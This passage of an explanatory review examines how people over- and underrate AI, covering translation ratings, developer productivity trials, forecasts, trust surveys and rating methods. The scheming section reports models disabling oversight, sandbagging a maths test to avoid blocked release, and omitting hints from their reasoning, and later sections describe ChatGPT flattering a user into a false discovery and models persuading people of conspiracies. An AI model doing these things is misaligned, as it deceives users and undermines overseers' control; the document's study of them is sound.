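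A larger study, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), separated the effect of the raters from the effect of the method. It re-evaluated translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition. In the official Chinese-to-English ratings, the only human translation included had ranked last of nine. The study collected new ratings on a simple scale from 0 to 6, once from crowd workers and once from professional translators. The crowd workers ranked that translation seventh of ten, and the professionals ranked it second, behind another human translation. When a separate group of professionals marked individual errors, the two human translations again took the top two places, by a wider margin.

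The crowd underrated human translations as much as it overrated machine ones. In the German test, linguists had reworded one human translation as freely as they could. The official crowd ratings put it last of ten, while professionals ranked it third, above every machine. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easy to check against the source.

The systems behind these results are now outdated. The 2018 system translated each sentence without seeing the rest of the article. General-purpose language models, which by 2025 were among the strongest translation systems for widely spoken languages, can process a whole document and keep a name consistent throughout. The old rankings don't show whether a 2026 model matches a professional translator, and the answer probably varies with the language and the kind of text.

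### Small models that sounded like ChatGPT

In 2023, developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers so that they would imitate it. Crowd workers rated the models' answers close to ChatGPT's, which suggested that anyone could copy a leading system cheaply. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that imitation improved the models' style and ability to follow instructions, but did much less for their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Tests of those abilities showed clear differences from ChatGPT that the crowd workers had trouble detecting.

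A few thousand good answers can teach a model how a helpful answer sounds, but they contain only a small part of what the larger model knows. The raters may have judged tone and instruction-following quite well, and those qualities matter to a user who wants a polite email rewritten. The mistake was to infer that the imitation models were about as capable as the larger model because people liked their answers about as much. The paper concluded that developers who wanted better open models needed stronger base models rather than more imitation. It tested the small models of 2023, and today's small models may be much better at the tasks those models failed.

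### Ape language and AI scheming

Claims about what a system intends are harder to check, because there is no source text or answer key to compare its output with. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines claims about scheming, which means "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", and compares the evidence for them with the evidence from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

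Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Her trainers could take this as an invented name, but she might also have signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both. Researchers tended to record such moments without asking how often a good combination would occur by chance. Several of them had also raised the animals like children and hoped for a historic discovery.

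The psychologist Herbert Terrace was at first enthusiastic about ape-language research. He recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers, and counted the signs. The videos showed that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. In a well-known 16-sign "sentence", Nim signed "Give orange me give eat orange" and then kept repeating those signs. An animal that had only learned that more signing brings food sooner would also do this. Funding for ape-language research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

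Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in research on scheming. In one experiment they discuss, researchers gave models a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told them that nothing else mattered. The models then found information suggesting that their developers wanted something different, and some disabled an oversight mechanism to keep pursuing the original goal. These models may have been plotting against their developers, or they may have been following an unusually emphatic instruction. Running the test with and without that instruction helps to distinguish the two explanations.

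A model's written reasoning can also be interpreted in several ways. When researchers slipped models a hint about the right answer, the models often switched to that answer but mentioned the hint in only 20% to 30% of cases. Some people have taken this as an attempt to deceive, but it could also mean that the written reasoning is an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer.

The paper recommends relying less on anecdotes, using proper control conditions, stating clearly which theory a test is meant to support, and avoiding words like "wants" or "knows" where the evidence doesn't justify them. The researchers, who worked at the UK AI Security Institute, say they want stronger methods because they take the risk seriously. They also accept that scheming is possible in principle, because models can learn unintended goals when developers specify rewards badly and can imitate the many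 human deceptions in their training text.

The comparison with ape research has limits. Some of the scheming studies already include controls. In one, a model scored lower on a mathematics test when it had read that scoring above 50% would prevent its release than when it had not. In another, only some versions of the prompt told the model that refusing harmful requests would lead to retraining. Researchers can also rerun a model thousands of times with small changes to the prompt, which was impossible with apes such as Washoe.

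How much evidence is enough depends on the claim. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish capability, what a system is able to do, from propensity, what it tends to do. One well-documented case of a model disabling its oversight shows that the model can do it, but doesn't show how often it would in ordinary use. If a model blackmails someone, that person is harmed whether or not "blackmail" correctly describes what happened inside the model, so safety researchers have reason to study the behaviour even while its interpretation is disputed.

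### Programmers who felt faster

People also misjudge what AI does for their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for the research organisation METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools for each task. The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so they couldn't tailor them to the tools.

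The developers' forecasts implied that a task needing 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with AI allowed. After the study, they believed such a task had taken about 80 minutes, but the measured average was 119. Among outside experts who had read a detailed description of the study, those in economics predicted 61 minutes and those in machine learning predicted 62.

The developers reported their own times for each task, so the surprising result and the mistaken impression came from the same people. But each developer did a task only once, with AI or without, and had to imagine how long it would have taken under the other condition, which is harder than timing a task.

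The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The trial tested experienced developers working on large, mature projects with high standards, using AI tools from early 2025. Fewer than half had used Cursor, the main tool, before. Becker and colleagues wrote that their results didn't show that AI was useless in other settings, or that later models would fail to speed up developers in this one. Claiming from the trial that "AI makes programmers slower" is the kind of generalisation they warned against.

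METR had difficulty when it tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, starting in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and that METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer holds back those five, the trial will find no effect.

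Ten of the original developers took part again. Their tasks took an estimated 18% less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR (2026) judged that developers were probably faster than a year before and that the true effect was probably larger than these estimates, but called the data very weak evidence of the effect's size. This judgement drew partly on conversations with participants, a kind of evidence that had proved unreliable in METR's first trial, but the pattern of missing tasks supported the same judgement.

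*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts that presented METR's update as new research showing an 18% productivity boost. The posts used the more favourable of two uncertain figures and left out METR's caution. Bowley's correction goes slightly too far the other way when it says that developers now won't work without AI. METR thought this problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

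Self-reports have become more enthusiastic. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of only 1.4 to 2 times. Both can be true, because people use AI for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as an interactive dashboard that is quick to build but not very important. Seven people gave at least two value estimates of ten times or more. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may also have overcorrected or done different work.

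Records of actual work show more mixed results than either the first trial or the survey. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain carried over to finished software. With agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A programmer could correctly feel faster at writing code while a colleague spent some of the saved time checking it.

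METR's latest design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned each participant one of two models and gave them eight hours to make the same piece of code run faster. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task, and it didn't measure the speed-up over working without AI.

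Some current claims rest on evidence that outsiders can't inspect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation.

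### Abilities that people dismissed or didn't foresee

People also underestimate AI abilities. One long-standing form of this mistake is the "AI effect", the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics objected that it had won by brute-force search. Reading printed text and recognising speech were also once central problems of AI, and came to be seen as ordinary software. The historian Pamela McCorduck called this an "odd paradox", because it leaves AI researchers with only the problems they haven't solved.

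The AI effect, in which people stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, isn't always a bias. People once assumed that good chess required general intelligence, and Deep Blue gave them a reason to drop that assumption. They can reasonably conclude that chess is a poorer test of intelligence than they thought, but not that Deep Blue played badly. The AI effect becomes an error about ability when people dismiss a machine because of how it works ("it's only searching", "it's only statistics") instead of looking at what it can do.

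A related mistake is the "confederate effect", in which judges in a Turing test take a human for a machine. At the 2003 Loebner Prize contest, each of the two hidden humans got a rating of "definitely a machine" from two judges. Judges often made the same mistake in the ELIZA experiments of 2023 and 2024. These judges had a fixed idea of what machine text looks like. A rater with such an idea can overrate or underrate an AI answer, depending on whether the answer fits it.

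The clearest recent underestimates are forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. The table gives some of the forecasts for the end of 2026.

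| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

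Mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

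Todd gives two explanations for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he expected it to fall partway back to the older trend. He also misread low scores, where a gain of two points can look like very little progress. A model that goes from 2% to 4% on a hard test has doubled its score, and if progress continues at the same rate, a model at 10% will next reach 20% rather than 12%.

Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described a very fast rise in AI abilities. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated that progress on its numerical predictions had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They raised this to about 75% after more data arrived in July. But the scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion in annualised revenue for September 2026, when Anthropic was earning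 around $65 billion. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

People can underestimate next year's models while overrating today's answers. A developer could believe that an AI tool had saved an hour when it had added one, and in the same week dismiss the idea that AI would soon solve famous problems in mathematics. The first belief is about work whose result the developer can't easily compare with anything, and the second is about how fast AI is improving. A rater's approval is therefore no more trustworthy because forecasters were too cautious, and progress may still be fast even if raters are gullible.

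### What calling it the ELIZA effect can prove

Sceptics sometimes answer a claim about an AI ability by saying that its supporters have fallen for the ELIZA effect. This may explain why they believe the claim, but people can believe something for a poor reason and still be right. How much their impression should count depends on how often people would be impressed if the system lacked the ability:

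odds after the impression = odds before × P(impressed if it has the ability) / P(impressed if it lacks it)

Suppose you think a system is equally likely to have or lack some ability. If people would be impressed 90% of the time when it has the ability and 60% of the time when it doesn't, then learning that they were impressed should raise your estimate from 50% to 60%. If they would be impressed 90% of the time either way, your estimate should stay at 50%. The ELIZA objection can therefore cancel the increase, but it can't lower your estimate below where it started.

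Researchers wrongly credited the apes Washoe and Nim with language. That mistake was a good reason to test the later claim that an AI system had mastered language carefully, but it wasn't evidence against it. A sceptic in 1980 could have concluded from the ape research that people will always imagine language in creatures that lack it, but Summerfield and colleagues say that an AI system has since mastered natural language.

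To refute a capability claim, a critic needs a result that would be unlikely if the system had the ability. Terrace got such a result by counting Nim's signs, as did the researchers who asked imitation models factual questions. The same kind of test can support a claim if the system succeeds where one that only seemed capable would fail, on enough cases to cover the claimed ability.

Forecasting is a useful example because forecasts can be checked against what happened, however persuasive the reasoning sounded. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters. On a scale where 0 means a tie, the programs scored −20.03 points per question relative to the professionals in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The summer difference was far from statistically significant.

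That is parity by the definition Microsoft used in 2018, and it has one of the same weaknesses, since a small or noisy sample can hide a real difference. Wilson says only that there isn't enough evidence to confirm that the professionals were ahead. The result also doesn't apply to AI forecasters in general. A team of all 274 programs scored −12.08, and professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking. But unlike Microsoft's result, this near-tie doesn't depend on whether a rater noticed an error.

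Results like these have changed the mind of at least one sceptic, the forecaster Robert de Neufville. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that he now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has a stake in the question, but the scores moved in the same direction. He thinks his earlier verdict was probably true at the time, and a 20-point gap in mid-2025 supports that.

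## What the public says it trusts, and what it relies on

Americans are warier of AI than they were five years ago, but far more of them use it. People who are wary of AI can still overrate its answers. Surveys mostly measure stated trust, which is what people say about AI in general, while the harm from a wrong answer depends on reliance, which is whether people act on that answer. In experiments, people who see a wrong AI answer usually accept it.

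### Wary users

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that ask about AI in different words. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the wording changed the size of the gap. In June 2026, 52% of Americans told Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac University asked a question without a middle answer, and 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In Pew's series, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since.

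Such questions are about the effects of AI rather than the accuracy of its answers. Someone may worry that AI will take people's jobs because they think it does those jobs well. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of adults hold that view, but we can infer little from this about how they would treat a chatbot's reply.

However, Americans are also wary when asked about accuracy. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that 9% are extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, while 49% have little or no confidence in it. Only 20% say it is easy to verify. Quinnipiac University found that 21% think they can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, 49% only some of the time, and 27% hardly ever.

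Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% use them daily. Sixty percent read the unrequested AI summaries above search results. Adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI, but are also the most likely to expect it to harm society.

Wealthy countries show a similar pattern. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to fear more for the future. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal worldwide, and that the same people often felt both. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that AI products make 62% of Britons nervous, compared with an average of 50% across countries.

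The Quinnipiac figures show that some people use AI despite distrusting it. In that poll, 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic. Even if that group included everyone who mostly trusts AI, at least 30% of Americans would have used it for research without trusting it most of the time. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a person can use a chatbot to get started and then check what it produces, or use it only for things it does well. A survey of attitudes can't show whether people behave this way.

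### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested what people do with wrong advice. Its five experiments, with 3,132 participants, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could always decline to answer. Only some had access to advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash.

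The researchers chose details that people rarely write about, so that a model trained mostly on text would tend to invent an answer. Step 3.5 Flash was wrong almost every time. Its answer for Monica's car, for example, was a Fiat 500, but she drives a blue Toyota Aygo. Questions the AI gets wrong help separate excessive trust from sensible delegation, which would be hard with a reliable AI because following good advice is sensible.

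In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with answers the model had produced in advance. This time, participants gave "I don't know" or similar responses 44% of the time without AI and 3% with it.

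The next three experiments added a financial incentive for half of the participants, who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The second of these showed a reminder of the payment with every question. The third also showed the AI's advice automatically, much as a search engine shows a summary. The table gives the percentage of questions that participants declined to answer and the percentage they got right.

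| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional advice, no money | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Optional advice, money | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| Optional advice, no money (repeat) | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| Optional advice, money and reminders | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Automatic advice, no money | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| Automatic advice, money and reminders | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

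Across the groups without money at stake, participants answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI must therefore have led some people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right, as well as to questions they would otherwise have admitted they couldn't answer. Together, the figures imply that participants gave wrong answers to about 45% of questions without AI and about 90% with it.

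Participants with AI also felt more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured confidence, compared with 29.6 for those without AI or money at stake. Asking about confidence may have encouraged guessing, which would explain why fewer people declined to answer in that experiment, even without AI.

When wrong answers cost them money, participants asked for advice less often and got more questions right, so they could resist it when they had a reason to. But they still did worse than people who had no AI. The sums were tiny, and larger ones might have made more difference.

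The results show how people rely on an AI that is nearly always wrong, which most users don't face. Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same questions. All three failed on Monica's car but were often right on the other five. Participants who had found chatbots reliable on film trivia had some reason to believe this one, and nothing in the experiment warned them that it was different. The study shows that people don't notice when their usually reasonable habit of trusting chatbots stops working, but not that they rely on AI too much overall.

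The participants were also volunteers from an online research site, not a representative sample. Roser left polls of volunteers out of his comparison because they can be badly biased. Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups sound, but the exact rates may not hold for the public. The experiment didn't record what participants thought of AI in general, so comparing it with the surveys can't show that the same people distrust AI and follow it anyway.

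### When the misleading AI gets better ratings

The film questions had little to do with what participants already believed. By contrast, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

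The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed and permission to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, and chance could explain the difference in size. Ordinary GPT-4o had nearly the same effects. On average, then, the AI was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth. But 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

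Participants in the first experiment also gave the misleading AI a higher rating for telling them things they hadn't heard before, 6.15 out of 10 compared with 5.14 for the AI that argued against the theory. They judged its arguments stronger and its manner more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. They considered the two AIs about equally unbiased.

This is partly because the researchers let both AIs invent evidence, and the fact-check classed 26.5% of the misleading AI's claims as false, compared with 11.8% of the other's. Invented evidence is new to everyone, so people were right that they had read something new, but some of it was false. Also, everyone had picked a theory they found partly believable, so the AI that argued against it had to challenge their judgement. The second experiment found the same preferences. However, when all four experiments are pooled, the AI that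 argued against the theories has a slightly higher overall rating. That conflicts with the paper's summary, so the finding about preferences is best taken as a result about GPT-4o.

Corrections worked well. After the conversation, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. People had not become attached to the theory, at least not within a few minutes. But they gave it up after a second chatbot conversation that nobody arranges outside an experiment, so their openness to correction also depended on which system they were talking to.

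The developer's choices also mattered a great deal. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than before, but lowered it by nearly the same amount as before when arguing against them. It still misled people somewhat by selecting true facts that suggested the wrong conclusion. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

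The experiments show what an AI can do when someone instructs it to mislead, not what chatbots normally do. They also excluded people who firmly believed or rejected the theory being discussed. Among the remaining participants, those who said they trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Wariness therefore seems to protect people somewhat, but it also makes them harder to persuade when the AI is right.

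### Imagined discoveries

In a few known cases, a chatbot has convinced someone over weeks that they have made a scientific breakthrough. The best-documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto. Hill and Freedman (2025) examined his conversations for The New York Times in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens*. In May 2025 Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi. Over the next three weeks he talked to it for some 300 hours and came to believe that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He contacted government agencies to warn them.

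Brooks doubted the discovery enough to ask ChatGPT more than 50 times whether it was real, and each time it reassured him. His doubts didn't help because he took them back to the source that had misled him. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was very unlikely to be true.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier on about 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude and found that roughly one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this and related harms, which fits the preference for agreement seen in other ratings. The reality-distortion category covers much more than imagined discoveries, and "potential" doesn't mean that the user ended up with a false belief. The rate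 is also per conversation, whereas Brooks's case built up over weeks. We don't know how many people have had an experience like his, but even a low rate can produce many cases when more than a billion people use AI.

Such a claim is also harder to dismiss on sight now that AI systems do solve open mathematical problems. A user may get equally enthusiastic replies whether or not the discovery is real. Someone in Brooks's position needs a check from outside the conversation, such as a specialist, a computer-checked proof, or at least a different AI system that is given the claim without the preceding weeks of encouragement.

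### Weighing the two mistakes

People can rely on wrong answers or fail to use right ones, and evidence for the second mistake comes largely from what people say they would do. Quinnipiac University asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 81% wanted both, and 14% wanted only the human, who would be the less accurate reader. Wanting both could be wise if the human catches errors the AI misses, but it could make the result worse if the human overrules the AI when it is right. AP-NORC found that 66% of Americans would be unlikely to accept something as factual on the basis of an AI's verification.

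Older research on advice, which Marcoccia and colleagues summarise, also found that people under-used it. They typically moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, when going halfway would have been more accurate. The film experiments found the reverse, perhaps because participants often had no estimate of their own to defend.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania measured both mistakes in one experiment. They gave people reasoning and knowledge questions with optional access to ChatGPT and secretly varied whether its answers were right. Participants followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time, according to AI Productivity's *UPenn Study*, so they could tell the two apart only slightly.

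Which mistake is more common depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose people keep those two rates and ask 100 questions, each with one right answer. If the AI is right on 50, they follow about 40 wrong answers and reject about 4 right ones. If it is right on 95, they follow about 4 wrong answers and reject about 7 right ones. That is about 11 errors, compared with 5 if they had followed every answer. So advice to be more sceptical helps with a weak system but can do harm with a strong one. Real users might trust a system more if it is nearly always right, which would change both rates.

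Counting mistakes also treats them all as equally serious, which they are not. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, L the cost of acting on it if it is wrong, and c the cost of checking it. If a check reliably finds errors, it is worth making when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time, and checking an answer takes effort the user values at $1. If a wrong answer about a recipe would waste $10 of ingredients, the expected loss from not checking is 20 cents, so checking isn't worth it. If a wrong answer about a medicine could do $10,000 of harm, the expected loss is $200, so the user should check even though the AI is just as accurate.

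A user's trust is calibrated when the probability they give an answer of being right matches how often the AI is right on that kind of question. A single figure for "AI" can't do this if accuracy varies between kinds of question. Suppose a chatbot is right on 98% of common questions and 30% of obscure ones, and a user asks 80 common questions and 20 obscure ones. The chatbot is right on about 84% overall. A user who gives every answer an 84% chance of being right is correct on average, but doubts the common answers too much and the obscure ones far too little. The people who told Quinnipiac that they trust AI "only some of the time" may or may not know which kinds of answers deserve that trust.

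Users can learn some of this by asking a system about a field they know well, though good results there may not carry over to another field. What they learn also goes out of date. Someone who had tried the film questions on Step 3.5 Flash would have been right to stop asking it about costumes and cars, but would then have been too suspicious of the newer models that answered most of the film questions correctly.

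## Rating methods that reduce the inflation

People often use published ratings to decide which AI answers to trust, but these ratings can be too high for the same reasons that one reader's verdict can. Researchers can improve ratings by changing what raters see, what they must write down and how much time they have. They can also measure how often raters are wrong and correct the totals afterwards. All of these methods still rely on human judgment, and most take extra time or money.

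### Rules written before the answers arrive

To stop raters from interpreting vague answers to fit the answer key, evaluation organisers can write down in advance which interpretations of each question they will accept, the right answer for each interpretation, and how many points a partial, vague or missing answer gets. They then test the rules on a small sample, fix whatever confuses people, and make no further changes.

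The rules should also specify the rating format. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 people judged 720 pairs of AI replies in two ways, by scoring each reply from 1 to 5 and by choosing the better of the two. A person's scores implied the same preference as their direct choice only 60% of the time, and in about 12% of cases the two contradicted each other outright. Neither format clearly increased agreement between raters. A researcher who collected both kinds of rating could therefore pick the more flattering result.

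Before seeing the answer key, raters should write down what result would show an answer to be wrong. If no result would, they should count it as no answer and give it no credit. Under this rule, the vague reply about database indexes loses all the points it earned under charitable marking. The rule would also stop raters from fitting a general statement to whatever happened, as the users of AI fortune-telling in *Divination by Prompt* did.

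A missing answer should still score better than a wrong one, because otherwise guessing never costs anything. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses w points. A guess with probability p of being right then gains p − w(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

p > w / (1 + w)

If abstaining scores zero and a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses three times as many points, the threshold rises to 75%. First Proof's October round used negative scores for wrong proofs, so expert referees can work with such a rule. Deciding in advance which readings of an output to accept is common advice, but no experiment seems to have measured how much inflation this removes.

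Strict rules can also make ratings worse. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend pilot studies and practice rounds but warn against trying to define a vague concept exhaustively. They retell the story of researchers whose detailed rules for classifying violence on television produced high agreement between raters but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

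A fixed key can also penalise a correct answer that its writers didn't foresee. This happens often in conversation, because many different replies can suit the same remark. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, give this as a reason not to score chatbots by comparing their replies with prewritten ones. Organisers who need a key can let raters flag an answer that it doesn't cover. Someone who doesn't know which system wrote the answer then decides whether it is correct, and the organisers apply that decision to every system.

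### Hiding who wrote the answer

Raters who know which model they are judging start with expectations about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models and a page describing it. A third read an accurate description, while the rest read about a stronger or weaker model from the same company. Before using their model, people who had read about a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among people who had read about a weaker one. After three tasks, including writing a message to apply for a sales job, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of the finished work depended only on the real model, not on the description.

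The paper concludes that the votes behind public leaderboards measure voters' expectations at least as much as they measure the models. Its evidence doesn't support a claim that broad, because Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until after the vote. The experiment better supports Arena's decision to hide the names.

Hiding the source also keeps raters from underrating AI systems. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), readers judged how well passages matched a literary style. They chose the AI-written passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when it was labeled as human-written.

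Hiding the source of each answer takes little effort, but raters may still recognise an AI's style. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) describes a way to check. Experts rated four unlabelled replies to a Reddit post in random order, then marked the ones they believed an AI had written. If most of those guesses are right, the raters effectively knew the source while rating. Rewriting every answer in one style, as Si and colleagues did with research proposals, makes the source harder to recognise. But it could introduce errors, so somebody has to check the new versions.

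### A verdict on each claim

An overall score lets one good feature make up for a fault or hide it. Organisers can apply Forer's lesson about personality sketches by splitting each AI answer into separate claims and asking evaluators to judge each one.

Recent evidence for splitting comes from automated graders. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared two graders of AI health advice with a panel of six experts. One gave overall scores based on general principles, and the other answered a series of yes-or-no questions. The yes-or-no grader's agreement with the experts was 0.876, where 1 is perfect, and the other's was 0.291. Splitting may help human raters less, and part of the improvement could come from better questions rather than from splitting.

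Giving human raters a separate box for each quality on one form may not keep their scores independent. In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters let an answer's irrelevance affect their scores for accuracy. Giving each claim to a different person would stop a rater's first impression from carrying over from one claim to the next, but it takes more people, and each of them needs enough context to understand the claim.

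Claim-by-claim checking also misses faults that don't appear in any single claim. An answer can leave out a crucial warning, or consist of true statements that suggest a false conclusion. In the translation re-tests, professionals had to read the whole article to notice that an app's name changed. Someone therefore still has to read the complete answer.

### Marking errors in a translation

Translation researchers have developed this kind of checking furthest. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, a rater highlights each faulty stretch of text, gives it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and grades its severity. Because each fault is highlighted, a second person can check it. A common formula adds five points for each major error and one for each minor error, so a lower total is better. According to *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*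 (2025), the WMT translation competition introduced MQM in 2021 because its simple 0-to-100 ratings had underrated good human translations.

MQM is slow to learn and apply. Its core version has 36 subcategories and the full version about 200. Raters often disagree about where an error begins and ends, what kind it is and how serious it is. A cheaper method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), drops the categories. The rater marks major and minor errors, then gives the translation a score from 0 to 100.

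Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, tested how much ratings depend on who does the marking and how long they take. They used English-to-Russian translations by seven AI systems and one human from the 2024 WMT competition, which had already collected ESA ratings. In-house raters with strong English repeated the ESA marking. The researchers also recruited 13 professional translators, who worked without time pressure and used a new method, RATE, with about ten error types, five severity levels, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

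| Raters | Method | Median time per translated segment | Errors marked per segment | Levels of quality told apart among the 8 translators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 |
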